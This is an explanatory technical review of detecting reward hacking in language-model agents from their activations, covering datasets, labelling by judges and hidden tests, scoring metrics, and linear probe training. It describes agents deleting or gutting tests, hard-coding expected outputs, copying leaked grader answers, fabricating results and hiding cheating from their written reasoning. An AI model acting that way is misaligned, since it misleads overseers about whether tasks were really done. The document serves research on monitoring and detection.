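# Detecting reward hacking from a language model's activations: how reliable linear probes, principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders are

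## Reward hacking, activations and how a detector is scored

Reward hacking means scoring well on a grader or reward by exploiting a gap in it instead of doing the intended task. Language models do it in tests, in training and sometimes in ordinary use, and the usual way to catch them is to read what they wrote. Researchers have also begun to examine models' activations, the vectors of numbers a model computes at each layer for each piece of text. A detector is the whole procedure that turns the activations or the text into a score, then uses the score to decide whether to flag reward hacking. Most detectors that work on activations use linear probes, principal component analysis or sparse autoencoders, and should be judged by how reliably they separate reward hacking from honest work.

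### What counts as reward hacking

A coding agent is a language model that writes code, runs tests on it and revises it. When a test fails because of a bug, the agent can repair the code or delete the test. If the remaining tests pass, a grader that only checks for passes gives the same mark either way. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with this example and lists similar ones: rewriting what a test checks for, hard-coding the expected outputs and treating the visible inputs as special cases.

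Reward hacking also occurs in writing tasks. A grader that counts expected keywords will give a high mark to a paragraph stuffed with them, whether or not the paragraph explains anything. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) used a judge model to label answers as hacks or honest attempts, and explicitly named keyword stuffing in the judge's instructions.

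In both cases the grader measures a stand-in for what people want. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), user ratings commonly stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing tests for working code.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a reward function scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm, samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a cheat scores well, training reinforces it just as it would a legitimate solution. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and so might hide things in the wrong cabinets.

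There is some direct evidence that this kind of training matters. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that involved tools and had shortcuts available. DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which has the same architecture and initial training but was then trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The two models differ in all their training after the initial stage, so the gap is an association and doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Models can also learn shortcuts without reinforcement learning. Rogero describes an image classifier that learned to detect pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital a scan came from.

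Reward hacking is less clearly defined than the two examples suggest. Thaman reserves the term for exploits aimed at the reward or the measurement, and uses "specification gaming" for the wider family of behaviour that follows a task's literal instructions but doesn't achieve their purpose. Thaman sorts reward hacking into six categories, including tampering with the grader's code, forging intermediate files and reading answers from places not mentioned in the task. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract records from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls when done honestly. It found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them in two calls.

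Whether an act counts as reward hacking can depend on how the prompt is worded. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test that tells a model it is being evaluated on "your ability" at chess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games. When Hoang added a file defining "your own ability" as what the model can work out by its own reasoning, the model used the engine in none of five games. A model that treats its tools as part of its ability arguably misread the first prompt rather than cheated, so a detector's labels are ambiguous in such cases.

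Some models cheat far more often than others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The averages range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

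### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, each roughly the size of a short word. It represents each token as a vector that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector, so information from earlier layers survives. This running sum is called the residual stream, and "activation" here mostly means its value at one layer and one token.

For each token, Qwen3-8B, the model that Jiang and colleagues monitored, produces a vector of 4,096 numbers at each of its 36 layers. An answer of 600 tokens therefore produces about 88 million numbers, which a detector has to reduce to a single score. Part of this reduction is pooling, which combines the scores or activations of many tokens into one score for the whole generation, for instance by averaging.

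What makes the reduction seem feasible is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents many concepts as directions in the space of activations. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives one formal version. At a fixed layer, the activation at token *t* for input *x* is

$$h_t(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_{j,t}(x)\, v_j$$

Here *b* is a constant, each $v_j$ is a direction of length one that stands for some interpretable concept, and $\alpha_{j,t}(x)$ is how much of that concept is present at this token. Projecting the activation onto a concept's direction gives an estimate of that amount. The projection multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. With three entries instead of 4,096, an activation of (2, −1, 0.5) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8, 0) give 1.2 − 0.8 + 0 = 0.4. The number is higher for an activation that points further along the direction,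 so it can serve as a detector's score.

The hypothesis has decent support for concepts such as sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, but it does not always hold. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, cites work that found days of the week and months of the year laid out in circles, which no single direction captures. A model also has to represent far more features than its residual stream has dimensions. Under the superposition hypothesis, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarises, it does this with directions that overlap, so a projection onto one feature's direction also includes a small contribution from other features.

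Applying the hypothesis to behaviours goes a step further than applying it to concepts like sentiment. If it holds for a behaviour, the projection onto that behaviour's direction should rise steadily with how much of the behaviour is present. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) treats this as an assumption to test. The assumption is a strong one for reward hacking, because the term covers acts as different as deleting a test, padding an essay with keywords and copying a leaked answer. Experiments are needed to show whether these acts share a direction inside a model. There could be several directions, or one that works for some hacks and fails on others.

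### Why read activations at all

The most concrete reason to use activations is that it takes little computation. The model already computes them to write its answer, so a detector only has to read them and do a little arithmetic. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) estimates that, for an answer of *L* tokens and activation vectors with *H* entries, a probe on the average activation takes about *LH* + 2*H* operations. A separate language model with *P* parameters takes about 2*PL* operations to read the same text. With 1,000 tokens, 5,000 entries and 8 billion parameters, the probe takes about 5 million operations and the separate model about 16 trillion.

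One activation detector from Jiang and colleagues added 3.2 milliseconds, while the model took 25.5 milliseconds to generate a single token. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) timed only the capture of activations from one layer of a 7-billion-parameter agent. It found no measurable delay when the agent handled one request at a time and a 0.067% delay when it handled eight.

The saving depends on access to the activations of the model that wrote the text, which outsiders using a company's interface don't have. They can instead run the text through a second, open model and probe that one, but this requires a full pass through the second model, and *When Do Model Internals Help?* found that text monitors were generally more accurate than these probes on complete responses.

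A detector that reads activations can also update its score while the model is still writing an answer, because each token's activations exist before the model writes the next token. This might let it stop a hack midway, but Jiang and colleagues scored unfinished turns by how much of the turn was complete, not by when the shortcut began, and they say this does not establish detection before the hack occurs.

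The third hope is that activations contain information that the text leaves out. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model cheated at least some of the time in cybersecurity tests. The models often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning, did not reliably admit it when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. The text was more informative in Thaman's study, where 72% of reward-hacking episodes came with an explicit rationale in the written reasoning. Some of those rationales are hard to recognise, though. For example, one model invented its evaluation results and saved an empty model file, and its reasoning explained this as a way to produce a valid submission under time pressure.

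When a model cheats without saying so in its text, its activations may not reveal any more than the text does. AISI notes that some models may have misunderstood what the rules allowed. Such a model may not represent the act as cheating, so a detector could pick up only the act itself, such as editing a test file, which a reader can also see in the output.

### Three methods, and the adapters behind much of the data

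A linear probe scores an activation vector by a weighted sum of its entries, with weights learned from examples labelled as hacking or honest. The simplest kind needs no further training. Its weights are the mean activation of the hacking examples minus the mean of the honest ones, which is called the difference-in-means direction.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, without using labels. These directions may be unrelated to reward hacking, so someone still has to check what each one tracks or pass the activations, reduced to these directions, to a classifier.

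A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that also learns without labels. It learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. Researchers often attach a human-readable description to each feature. A detector built on an SAE usually also includes a classifier, trained on labelled examples to learn which features are associated with hacking.

These methods can be combined. Wilhelm and colleagues run activations through a sparse autoencoder, compress the features with PCA and finish with a linear classifier. However, extra stages reduce the compute savings. *GateWatch* (2026), which describes a low-compute monitoring system, counts computing SAE features as added overhead compared with a plain probe.

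Each of these detectors needs hacking and honest generations for training or testing, and adapters are a convenient source of both. An adapter is a small set of added weights that fine-tunes a model while its original weights stay fixed. The usual type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Researchers can swap or remove an adapter, so one base model can supply both a hacking version and an honest one. Wilhelm and colleagues trained a "hack" adapter on examples of reward hacking and a "control" adapter on general instructions, then gave both the same prompts. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) steer what a model learns from detected hacks into an adapter, then remove it after training to reduce reward hacking.

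### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector scores ten generations, four of which are reward hacking, and flags every generation that scores 0.5 or more. The ground truth is each generation's true label, together with the procedure that produced that label.

| Generation | Ground truth | Score | Flag at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | hacking | 0.95 | yes |
| B | hacking | 0.88 | yes |
| C | honest | 0.74 | yes |
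| D | hacking | 0.69 | yes |
| E | honest | 0.55 | yes |
| F | hacking | 0.41 | no |
| G | honest | 0.33 | no |
| H | honest | 0.27 | no |
| I | honest | 0.12 | no |
| J | honest | 0.05 | no |

Recall is the share of hacking examples that the detector flags. It flags A, B and D but misses F, so recall is 3/4, or 0.75. The false positive rate is the share of honest examples that it flags. It flags two of the six, C and E, so the rate is 2/6, or 0.33. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are hacking, here 3/5, or 0.60. F1 combines precision and recall into one number by dividing twice their product by their sum, which gives 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 = 0.67.

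Unlike these four measures, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random hacking example scores higher than a random honest one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect ranking, and anything below 0.5 means the detector tends to score honest examples higher. Four hacking and six honest generations make 24 pairs. A and B each score higher than all six honest generations, D scores higher than five and F higher than four, so 21 of the 24 pairs are ranked correctly and the AUROC is 0.875. Jiang and colleagues calculate AUROC separately for each programming problem and then average the results, so that a detector can't raise its score just by distinguishing problems where hacking is more likely.

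Raising the threshold to 0.8 makes the detector flag only A and B. Recall falls to 0.50, the false positive rate falls to zero and precision rises to 1, but F1 stays at 0.67. F1 therefore can't help a team choose between the two thresholds, even though a team that has to investigate every flag would choose differently from one that must not miss a hack.

Precision and F1 also depend on the base rate, the share of all generations that are reward hacking. If the six honest generations were replaced by sixty with the same spread of scores, recall and false positive rate at the 0.5 threshold would not change, and neither would AUROC. But there would be 20 false flags alongside the three correct ones, so precision would fall to 0.13 and F1 to 0.22. A high F1 on a test set that is half hacking is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector works where hacking is rare.

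Every score is calculated as if the ground-truth labels were correct. Wilhelm and colleagues, for example, report F1 against labels that GPT-4o assigned by reading the finished answers. Their scores therefore measure how often the activation detector agrees with GPT-4o, and any disagreement counts as the detector's error.

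## Collecting examples and labelling which ones are reward hacking

A detector learns whatever separates the examples labelled as reward hacking from those labelled as honest. If some hacks are mislabelled as honest, the detector learns to classify them as honest too, and testing it on data with the same labelling error won't reveal the problem. Anyone building a detector therefore has to decide where to get examples and how to determine which ones are reward hacking.

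### School of Reward Hacks

A common source of examples is School of Reward Hacks, a dataset that Taylor, Chua and colleagues published in 2025. Each task is a single request that includes the method for scoring the answer, and that method has an obvious loophole. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) mentions a thank-you note scored by counting phrases like "grateful". Most of the tasks are harmless writing jobs like this one, and 100 involve code.

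School of Reward Hacks contains 1,073 tasks, according to *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that merges eleven public datasets. GPT-4o was instructed to write the answers, and an LLM judge (a language model that assigns labels) checked them. 973 tasks have both a hacking answer and an honest one, and the other 100 have only a hacking answer. The pairs are useful because both answers respond to the same prompt, so a detector can't tell them apart by topic.

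The dataset covers only some kinds of reward hacking. Its tasks take one turn and involve no tools, so the model has no test runner to patch and no answer key to find. The prompts also state the flawed metric, whereas real tasks often don't. A detector trained only on this dataset gets many examples of keyword stuffing but none of an agent tampering with its environment.

### Sources of ground truth

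The easiest way to label text is by which model wrote it, because nobody has to read the outputs. Wilhelm and colleagues trained their classifiers this way, counting everything from their "hack" adapter, which had been trained on School of Reward Hacks, as hacking and everything from their "control" adapter as honest.

A model trained to hack doesn't hack every time, so labelling examples by which model produced them introduces errors. Khursheed and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in coding environments that rewarded cheating. On one set of new coding tasks, its hack rate rose from 3% to 38%. If every response from the trained model on those tasks had been labelled as hacking, 62% of those labels would have been wrong. Two fine-tuned models can also differ in tone, length and format, and a detector can score well on labels based on model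 identity by picking up those differences.

An LLM judge avoids this error because it reads each output. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) includes a judge prompt for School of Reward Hacks that counts an answer as a hack if it exploits the stated metric "in a way the requester would clearly not want". The judge also records whether the model's written reasoning never considered gaming the metric, considered it and decided against it, or went ahead. This label is particularly useful for work on activations because a model that considers a hack in its reasoning and rejects it may still represent the hack internally. A detector that flags the honest answer could be correctly detecting that representation.

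A judge's accuracy depends heavily on the material. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems in a folder where they could read and edit the tests. A person then reviewed every suspicious submission. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 as the judge wrongly flagged one solution, which had an adjustable parameter, and missed no known hacks. The comparison covered 308 submissions with only 12 confirmed hacks, so it is weak evidence about which judge is best.

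Nine of the problems had tests that were wrong or rejected valid answers, which made their solutions much harder to label. In one case, the code calculated the right answer and then hard-coded the number of decimal places the grader required. GPT-5 labelled this a hack, but the human reviewers didn't. In another, the agent's code matched an incorrect test case. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the tests, so the code may have looked like an honest mistake.

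The definition of reward hacking in the judge's instructions can affect the labels more than the judge's accuracy does. Gabor and colleagues had a separate category for "heuristic" solutions, such as code that solves small inputs by brute force and prints 0 for all large ones. GPT-5 marked 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as reward hacking when heuristic solutions were excluded, and 25.3% when they were included.

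Judges do much worse on long conversations with subtler hacks. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 write realistic coding sessions, with and without hacks, and asked three software engineers to check them. The resulting 517 sessions averaged about 26 turns. The best judge, GPT-5.2, reached an F1 score (averaged over the hacking and honest classes) of 0.45 when given one session at a time and 0.63 when given several to compare. Claude Opus 4.5 as a judge never flagged an honest session but missed a large share of the hacks. Judges often labelled a hack as honest because the user in the session had accepted the result, or because the agent had been open about what it was doing.

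Researchers often check a judge by asking a second model to label the same examples. They usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of examples on which the two agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two labellers who each flag a random 10% of examples agree 82% of the time, and their kappa is zero.

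But models can agree closely with each other and still mislabel many examples. In the study by Deshpande and colleagues, the three best judges agreed with each other on 90.9% of cases, with a kappa of 0.81, even though they scored poorly against the human labels. They apparently missed many of the same hacks.

Hidden tests can flag possible reward hacking without a judge's opinion. Researchers show the agent some test cases and hold back others. Code that passes the visible cases but fails the hidden ones is suspicious, because hard-coded answers only work for the cases the agent could see. In *EvilGenie*, fourteen submissions fit this pattern, but only seven were reward hacking. Three were heuristic solutions, and the other four were honest attempts. Three of those four were too slow, and one missed an edge case.

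Hidden tests also miss some hacks. Some of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every test, visible and hidden, because the test cases covered too few situations. In one run, Gemini edited the test script but still submitted correct code, so no hidden test could have detected the edit. Some of Claude's attempts at hard-coding failed even the visible tests, so they look like ordinary failures under this method.

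ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini published in 2025, avoids false alarms by changing tests so that they contradict the task. An agent that follows the task can't pass, so any pass counts as a hack. This method still misses attempted hacks that fail. Gabor and colleagues also point out that many of the recorded hacks consist of correcting a wrong test, which is arguably what a user would want, although the instructions forbade it.

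People usually have the final say on labels, but they disagree too. The engineers who checked the coding sessions for Deshpande and colleagues agreed with a kappa of 0.78 on whether a session contained any hack, so differences of a percentage point or two between detectors on such data mean little.

The choice of examples to check by hand also matters. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 400 submissions that an automatic rule had labelled as hacks, and all 400 were hacks. This is good evidence that the rule raises few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many hacks the rule missed, because the sample contained no submissions labelled honest.

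### The HackTrace dataset

Jiang and colleagues used a judge, hidden tests and a human audit to label 173,561 trajectories, each recording one attempt at a programming problem. Qwen3-8B had up to three turns per problem, of at most 600 tokens each, and received the result of running a test file after every turn. In the editable version, it could rewrite the test file as well as its solution, while in the read-only version it could change only the solution. Twelve hidden test cases per problem checked whether the code worked.

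The judge, GPT-5.4, received much more information than the one in *EvilGenie*. It received the problem, the original and final test files, an automatic comparison of the two, the final code, and the results on both visible and hidden tests. It sorted each trajectory into one of eight categories. Four of them count as shortcuts: test tampering, hard-coding, special-casing and bypassing the evaluation (for example, by printing "ALL PASS").

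About 20% of all trajectories were labelled as shortcuts. In the version of the task with editable tests, 98% of the shortcuts were test tampering, while in the version with read-only tests, all of them were hard-coding or special-casing.

The first round of labelling missed about a quarter of the positives in the final total. To save effort, Jiang and colleagues sent the judge only trajectories that had passed the visible tests or changed the test file, and they skipped very short solutions. They then checked a random sample of 1,000 skipped trajectories from the editable version and found 104 shortcuts. In 99 of these, the agent had emptied or gutted the test file and written no solution. Judging all the trajectories of this kind, along with the failed read-only attempts, added 8,413 positives that had previously counted as honest.

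A rule still labels 36,661 trajectories as honest without a judge, because they are editable-test runs that failed the visible tests and did not edit the test file. In the random sample, 5 of the 901 such trajectories contained a shortcut, so the remaining labelling error is probably small.

Two further checks support the labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 107,035 trajectories from earlier rounds of data collection and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 95.9% of them, with a kappa of 0.90. A human annotator, who didn't know the judge's verdicts, labelled 305 test trajectories and agreed with the final labels on 97.0%, with a kappa of 0.94. The annotator checked both honest and hacking labels, including 30 that came from the rule, and confirmed all 30.

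The judge and the annotator disagreed on nine cases. In two, the judge had flagged code that always prints the same output, when that output was correct for every input. Five were edits to the test file that the annotator didn't consider shortcuts, and two were borderline cases of special-casing. Agreement on the exact category was only 78.5%, so the labels are more reliable for whether a shortcut occurred than for which kind it was.

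This audit does not measure the overall error rate, because Jiang and colleagues chose a similar number of trajectories from each category instead of sampling at random. The single annotator also used a language model to help read the code. The labels describe only the final files, so a trajectory counts as honest if the agent wrote a shortcut and later removed it, even though activations from an earlier turn might reflect the shortcut.

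Jiang and colleagues split the data by programming problem so that a detector can't score well just by memorizing how often the agent cheated on each problem. The training set has 133,009 trajectories from 375 problems, and the test set has 40,552 from 315 others.

### Attempted and successful hacks

The most useful labelling result from HackTrace concerns hacks that don't work. Suppose an agent deletes a failing test, but another test still fails. The agent tried to cheat and gained nothing. Jiang and colleagues gave every trajectory two labels to cover such cases:

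$$y_{\text{attempt}} = \mathbf{1}[A], \qquad y_{\text{success}} = \mathbf{1}[A]\,\mathbf{1}[G]$$

*A* means that the final files contain a shortcut, and *G* means that the code passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

| Final files | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Attempt label | Success label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
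| shortcut | pass | fail | 1 | 1 |
| shortcut | fail | either | 1 | 0 |
| shortcut | pass | pass | 1 | 0 |
| no shortcut | either | either | 0 | 0 |

The third row covers only 150 read-only trajectories. In nearly all of them, the model adds special cases for the visible inputs, though its code works without them.

They then trained the same detectors once on each label and tested how well they ranked attempts above honest work in the editable version. The activation detectors trained on attempts reached an AUROC of 0.962 to 0.998. Detectors trained only on successes, including some text-based ones, scored between 0.133 and 0.650, and most were well below 0.5. Because the text-based detectors failed in the same way, the labels caused the failure, not the use of activations.

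Scores that low mean the detectors ranked most pairs backwards. For example, a detector trained on successes might score six trajectories for one problem, giving 0.9 to the one successful hack, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to three honest trajectories, and 0.2 and 0.1 to two failed hacks. Measured against the success label, its AUROC is 1, because the successful hack scores higher than the other five trajectories. Measured against the attempt label, the three hacks are positives and the three honest trajectories are negatives, which makes nine pairs. Only the three pairs with the successful hack are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.33.

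Failed hacks may get such low scores because of how the training data were labelled. In the editable version, 11,003 training trajectories contained an attempt, but only 294 of those succeeded. The success label made the other 10,709 negatives. To pick out the few successes, a classifier has to lower a trajectory's score for typical signs of a failed hack, such as an emptied test file with no solution beside it. Honest trajectories don't have these signs, so they can score higher than the failed hacks.

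The first round of labels provides a test of this explanation because it counted trajectories with emptied test files as honest. Under those labels, one activation detector ranked these trajectories against honest failures with an AUROC of 0.16. Another, which averages the scores of the highest-scoring tokens, still reached 0.80, so the effect of bad labels depends partly on the detector.

Another possible explanation is that the detectors had seen too little successful test tampering, since almost 98% of the successes in the combined training data came from the read-only version. Jiang and colleagues checked this by training only on editable-test data, with 294 positive examples for each label, drawn from the same problems. An activation detector trained on attempts scored 0.941, and one trained on successes scored 0.435. The number of examples therefore explains little of the difference.

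The difference is smaller with read-only tests, where 79% of the attempts in the training data succeeded and the two labels mostly coincide. On failed attempts alone, training on successes rather than attempts lowered the AUROC of most activation detectors by 0.05 to 0.15, but detectors that learn which tokens to focus on scored about 0.99 with either label. The problem recurred with editable tests in a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Detectors trained on successes had AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.70 for identifying attempts, compared with 0.84 to 0.995 for those trained on attempts.

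Whether to label attempts or successes depends on the detector's purpose. Measuring how much cheating has inflated a benchmark score requires finding successful cheating, and the detectors trained on attempts were mediocre at this, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.82 in the editable version. Attempts are better to label for monitoring an agent or discouraging cheating during training, since a model that tries and fails may succeed next time.

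Some public datasets leave failed hacks out of both the hacking and honest classes. Quan and colleagues exclude 41 unsuccessful cheating attempts from one of their eleven sources, and 1,441 ambiguous attempts that earned no reward from another. A good score on such data doesn't show how a detector treats failed hacks.

### Elicited and spontaneous examples

Most of the shortcuts in HackTrace occurred because the prompts allowed them. The prompt for the editable version included an instruction to make the tests pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY". The read-only prompt went further and defined printing the expected outputs for the example inputs as success. An earlier prompt that only described the tests as read-only produced no cheating in 160 attempts.

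Jiang and colleagues later collected 4,000 trajectories with a neutral read-only prompt. The agent took a shortcut in 37 of them, or 0.9%, compared with about 22% under the permissive prompt. Eliciting hacks therefore makes it more practical to collect many positives. The read-only training set has 15,326 positives among 76,392 trajectories, and collecting that many at the neutral rate would have taken about 1.7 million.

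However, models can cheat far more often than 0.9% of the time without encouragement. When Jiang and colleagues removed only the phrase "by any means necessary" from the editable prompt, the agent still took shortcuts in 19.5% of 3,040 trajectories, slightly more than the 16.3% in the original test data, so being able to edit the tests was enough to lead to cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks for other agents, whose average rates of reward hacking ranged from about 21% to 76%.

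If a prompt elicits hacks by saying that printing the expected outputs is fine, a model that prints them is arguably following instructions. Jiang and colleagues define a shortcut by the designer's aim, which is a general solution that passes the hidden tests, rather than by what the prompt allows. This definition gives consistent labels, but it doesn't show whether the model's activations look the same when it cheats with permission as when it cheats without.

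Activation detectors trained on the permissive data had AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00 on the neutral trajectories. This is encouraging, but with read-only tests the result is based on only 37 shortcuts from 10 problems. The hacking and honest examples in each version of HackTrace came from the same permissive prompt, so a detector couldn't separate them by recognising the permission. It could do so in a dataset that used one prompt to obtain hacks and another to obtain honest answers.

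Reinforcement learning can also produce hacks without anyone asking for them, because cheating earns the model reward. *SimHack* (2026) recorded training runs on 992 programming problems where the model could overwrite the tests, and on another 950 where it could hard-code answers to visible examples. But reinforcement learning also changes the model, so a detector may have to work on activations that differ from those it was trained on.

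Of the eleven datasets that Quan and colleagues assembled, six contain only prompted behaviour, three contain only unprompted behaviour and two contain both.

### A checklist for a study's labels

- Did a person, a judge or a test assess each output, or does the label just record which model or prompt produced it?
- Do failed hacks count as hacking or as honest, or did the researchers drop them?
- Could the judge see the tests and the results of running the code?
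- Did people check a sample of the honest labels as well as the hacking ones?
- Do both classes come from the same prompts, and does the test set contain only tasks that are absent from the training set?
- Did the prompt request or permit the hacks, and if so, did the researchers also test on hacks that nobody asked for?

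## Training a linear probe

Once the examples have labels, training a linear probe means finding one weight for each entry of the activation vector. Developers usually do this with logistic regression, but subtracting one class's average activation from the other's takes less computation. With either method, the developer also has to choose which layer to read and how to combine hundreds of token scores into one. The way the scores are combined can determine whether the probe works at all on long texts.

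### From recorded activations to weights

The first step is to run each labelled generation through the model and save the residual stream at the relevant tokens. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception, they used only tokens from the assistant's reply, because the system prompt contained the word "honest" or "deceptive", which revealed the label. For high-stakes situations, they dropped the markers that separate chat turns, because these made up 53% of the tokens in the training examples, were identical in both classes and diluted the average. For reward hacking, the relevant tokens are usually the ones the agent wrote. Jiang and colleagues recorded activations from the agent's final turn, and for some probes used only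 the tokens inside code blocks.

The second step is to standardise. For each entry *j* of the activation vector, the developer subtracts the training set's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

$$z_j = \frac{x_j - m_j}{s_j}$$

New activations go through the same transformation, with the same $m_j$ and $s_j$. Raw activations differ greatly in scale between models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports an average within-class variance per entry of about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. Without standardisation, the same training settings would have very different effects on probes for the two models.

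The third step is to fit the weights. Logistic regression converts a weighted sum into a probability of hacking:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top z + b)}}$$

Training looks for the weights *w* and the constant *b* that make this probability high for hacking examples and low for honest ones. Jiang and colleagues minimised

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i c_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w^\top z_i + b)}\right)$$

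where $y_i$ is +1 for hacking and −1 for honest. The sum is the loss. A hacking example whose weighted sum comes to +2 adds 0.13 to it, and one that comes to −2, on the wrong side, adds 2.13. The factor $c_i$ gives both classes the same total influence. HackTrace's training set has about four honest trajectories for every hacking one, so each hacking trajectory counts about four times as much.

The first term is the regularisation penalty, which keeps the weights small. It's needed because, with 4,096 weights and only a few hundred examples, some set of weights will fit almost any labelling perfectly, even a random one. A smaller *C* makes the penalty stronger relative to the loss. Jiang and colleagues set *C* to 0.5.

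The software's stopping rule can also affect a probe's scores. For one probe, the default settings of scikit-learn, a widely used library, stopped training early without a warning. Its scores had a correlation of 0.956 with those of the fully trained probe, though the AUROC differed by only 0.0004. The partly trained probe ranked examples almost as well, but a threshold chosen for one version might not suit the other.

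### Choosing a layer

The standard way to choose a layer is cross-validation. In the three-fold version, the developer splits the training data into three parts. For each layer, the developer trains a probe on two parts and tests it on the third, repeating this until each part has been the test set once, then picks the layer with the highest average AUROC. For coding data, all attempts at one problem should go in the same part, for the same reason that HackTrace's training and test sets share no problems. Bajwa and Poesio likewise kept both members of each matched pair in the same part.

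They found that the best layer was 12 of 32 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes situations. For deception, every layer from 11 to 20 had an AUROC of at least 0.996 in cross-validation, so the choice among them hardly mattered. Sadeghi and Becker instead chose a layer in advance, at about 44% of each model's depth. When they later tested ten depths, that layer's AUROC, averaged over three concepts, was within 0.004 of the best in all three models. A layer near the middle is therefore a sensible default when there isn't enough data for a search, though none of these concepts was reward hacking.

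Jiang and colleagues combined probes from 22 layers instead of picking one layer. They used two ways of pooling (mean and last token) and two sets of tokens (all of them, or only the code) for each layer, which made 88 probes. They then used cross-validation to rank the probes and choose how many of the top ones to add together. Every option scored about 0.999, and using all 88 came first by less than 0.0001. On the test problems, the 88 probes together had an AUROC of 0.974, while the top 44 would have had 0.989. Cross-validation can't distinguish good choices from worse ones when the validation data are this easy, so a harder validation set would be more useful than a longer search.

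### Difference in means and whitening

The difference-in-means direction needs no fitting at all:

$$\theta = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

Here $\mu_{+}$ and $\mu_{-}$ are the mean activations for the hacking and honest examples. If the examples come in pairs that share a prompt, subtracting one mean from the other cancels much of what the two answers in each pair have in common.

The difference in means ignores how much activations vary within each class. Suppose an activation has two entries, and the class means differ by 2 on the first and by 1 on the second. The variance within each class is 4 on the first entry and 0.25 on the second. The difference in means, (2, 1), gives the noisier entry twice the weight of the other. If the noise is normally distributed, this direction has an AUROC of 0.81.

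Whitening corrects for this by multiplying by the inverse of Σ, the covariance matrix within the classes:

$$\theta_{\text{white}} = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+} - \mu_{-})$$

In the example, this divides the difference in each entry by that entry's variance, which gives (0.5, 4). The probe now gives most weight to the entry with the lower variance, and the AUROC rises to 0.94.

Real activations make whitening harder. For a vector of 4,096 entries, Σ contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers. With fewer examples than entries it has no inverse at all, so Sadeghi and Becker use

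$$\theta_\lambda = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_{+} - \mu_{-})$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives back the plain difference in means, and a small one applies nearly the full correction. Setting λ to the average variance per entry is a middle course that means the same thing in every model.

If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the fully whitened direction gives the highest possible AUROC, and logistic regression finds the same direction given enough data. The two directions can differ when there are fewer examples than entries in the activation vector. A logistic probe with almost no penalty tends towards the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest examples of either class, so a few borderline examples can determine it.

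This probably helps explain why logistic weights are less reproducible. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) split its topics in half, computed a direction from each half and compared the two. On English text in one model, the agreement was 0.858 for difference in means and 0.516 for logistic regression, where 1 means identical directions. On Yoruba text, however, the agreement for difference in means was only 0.105.

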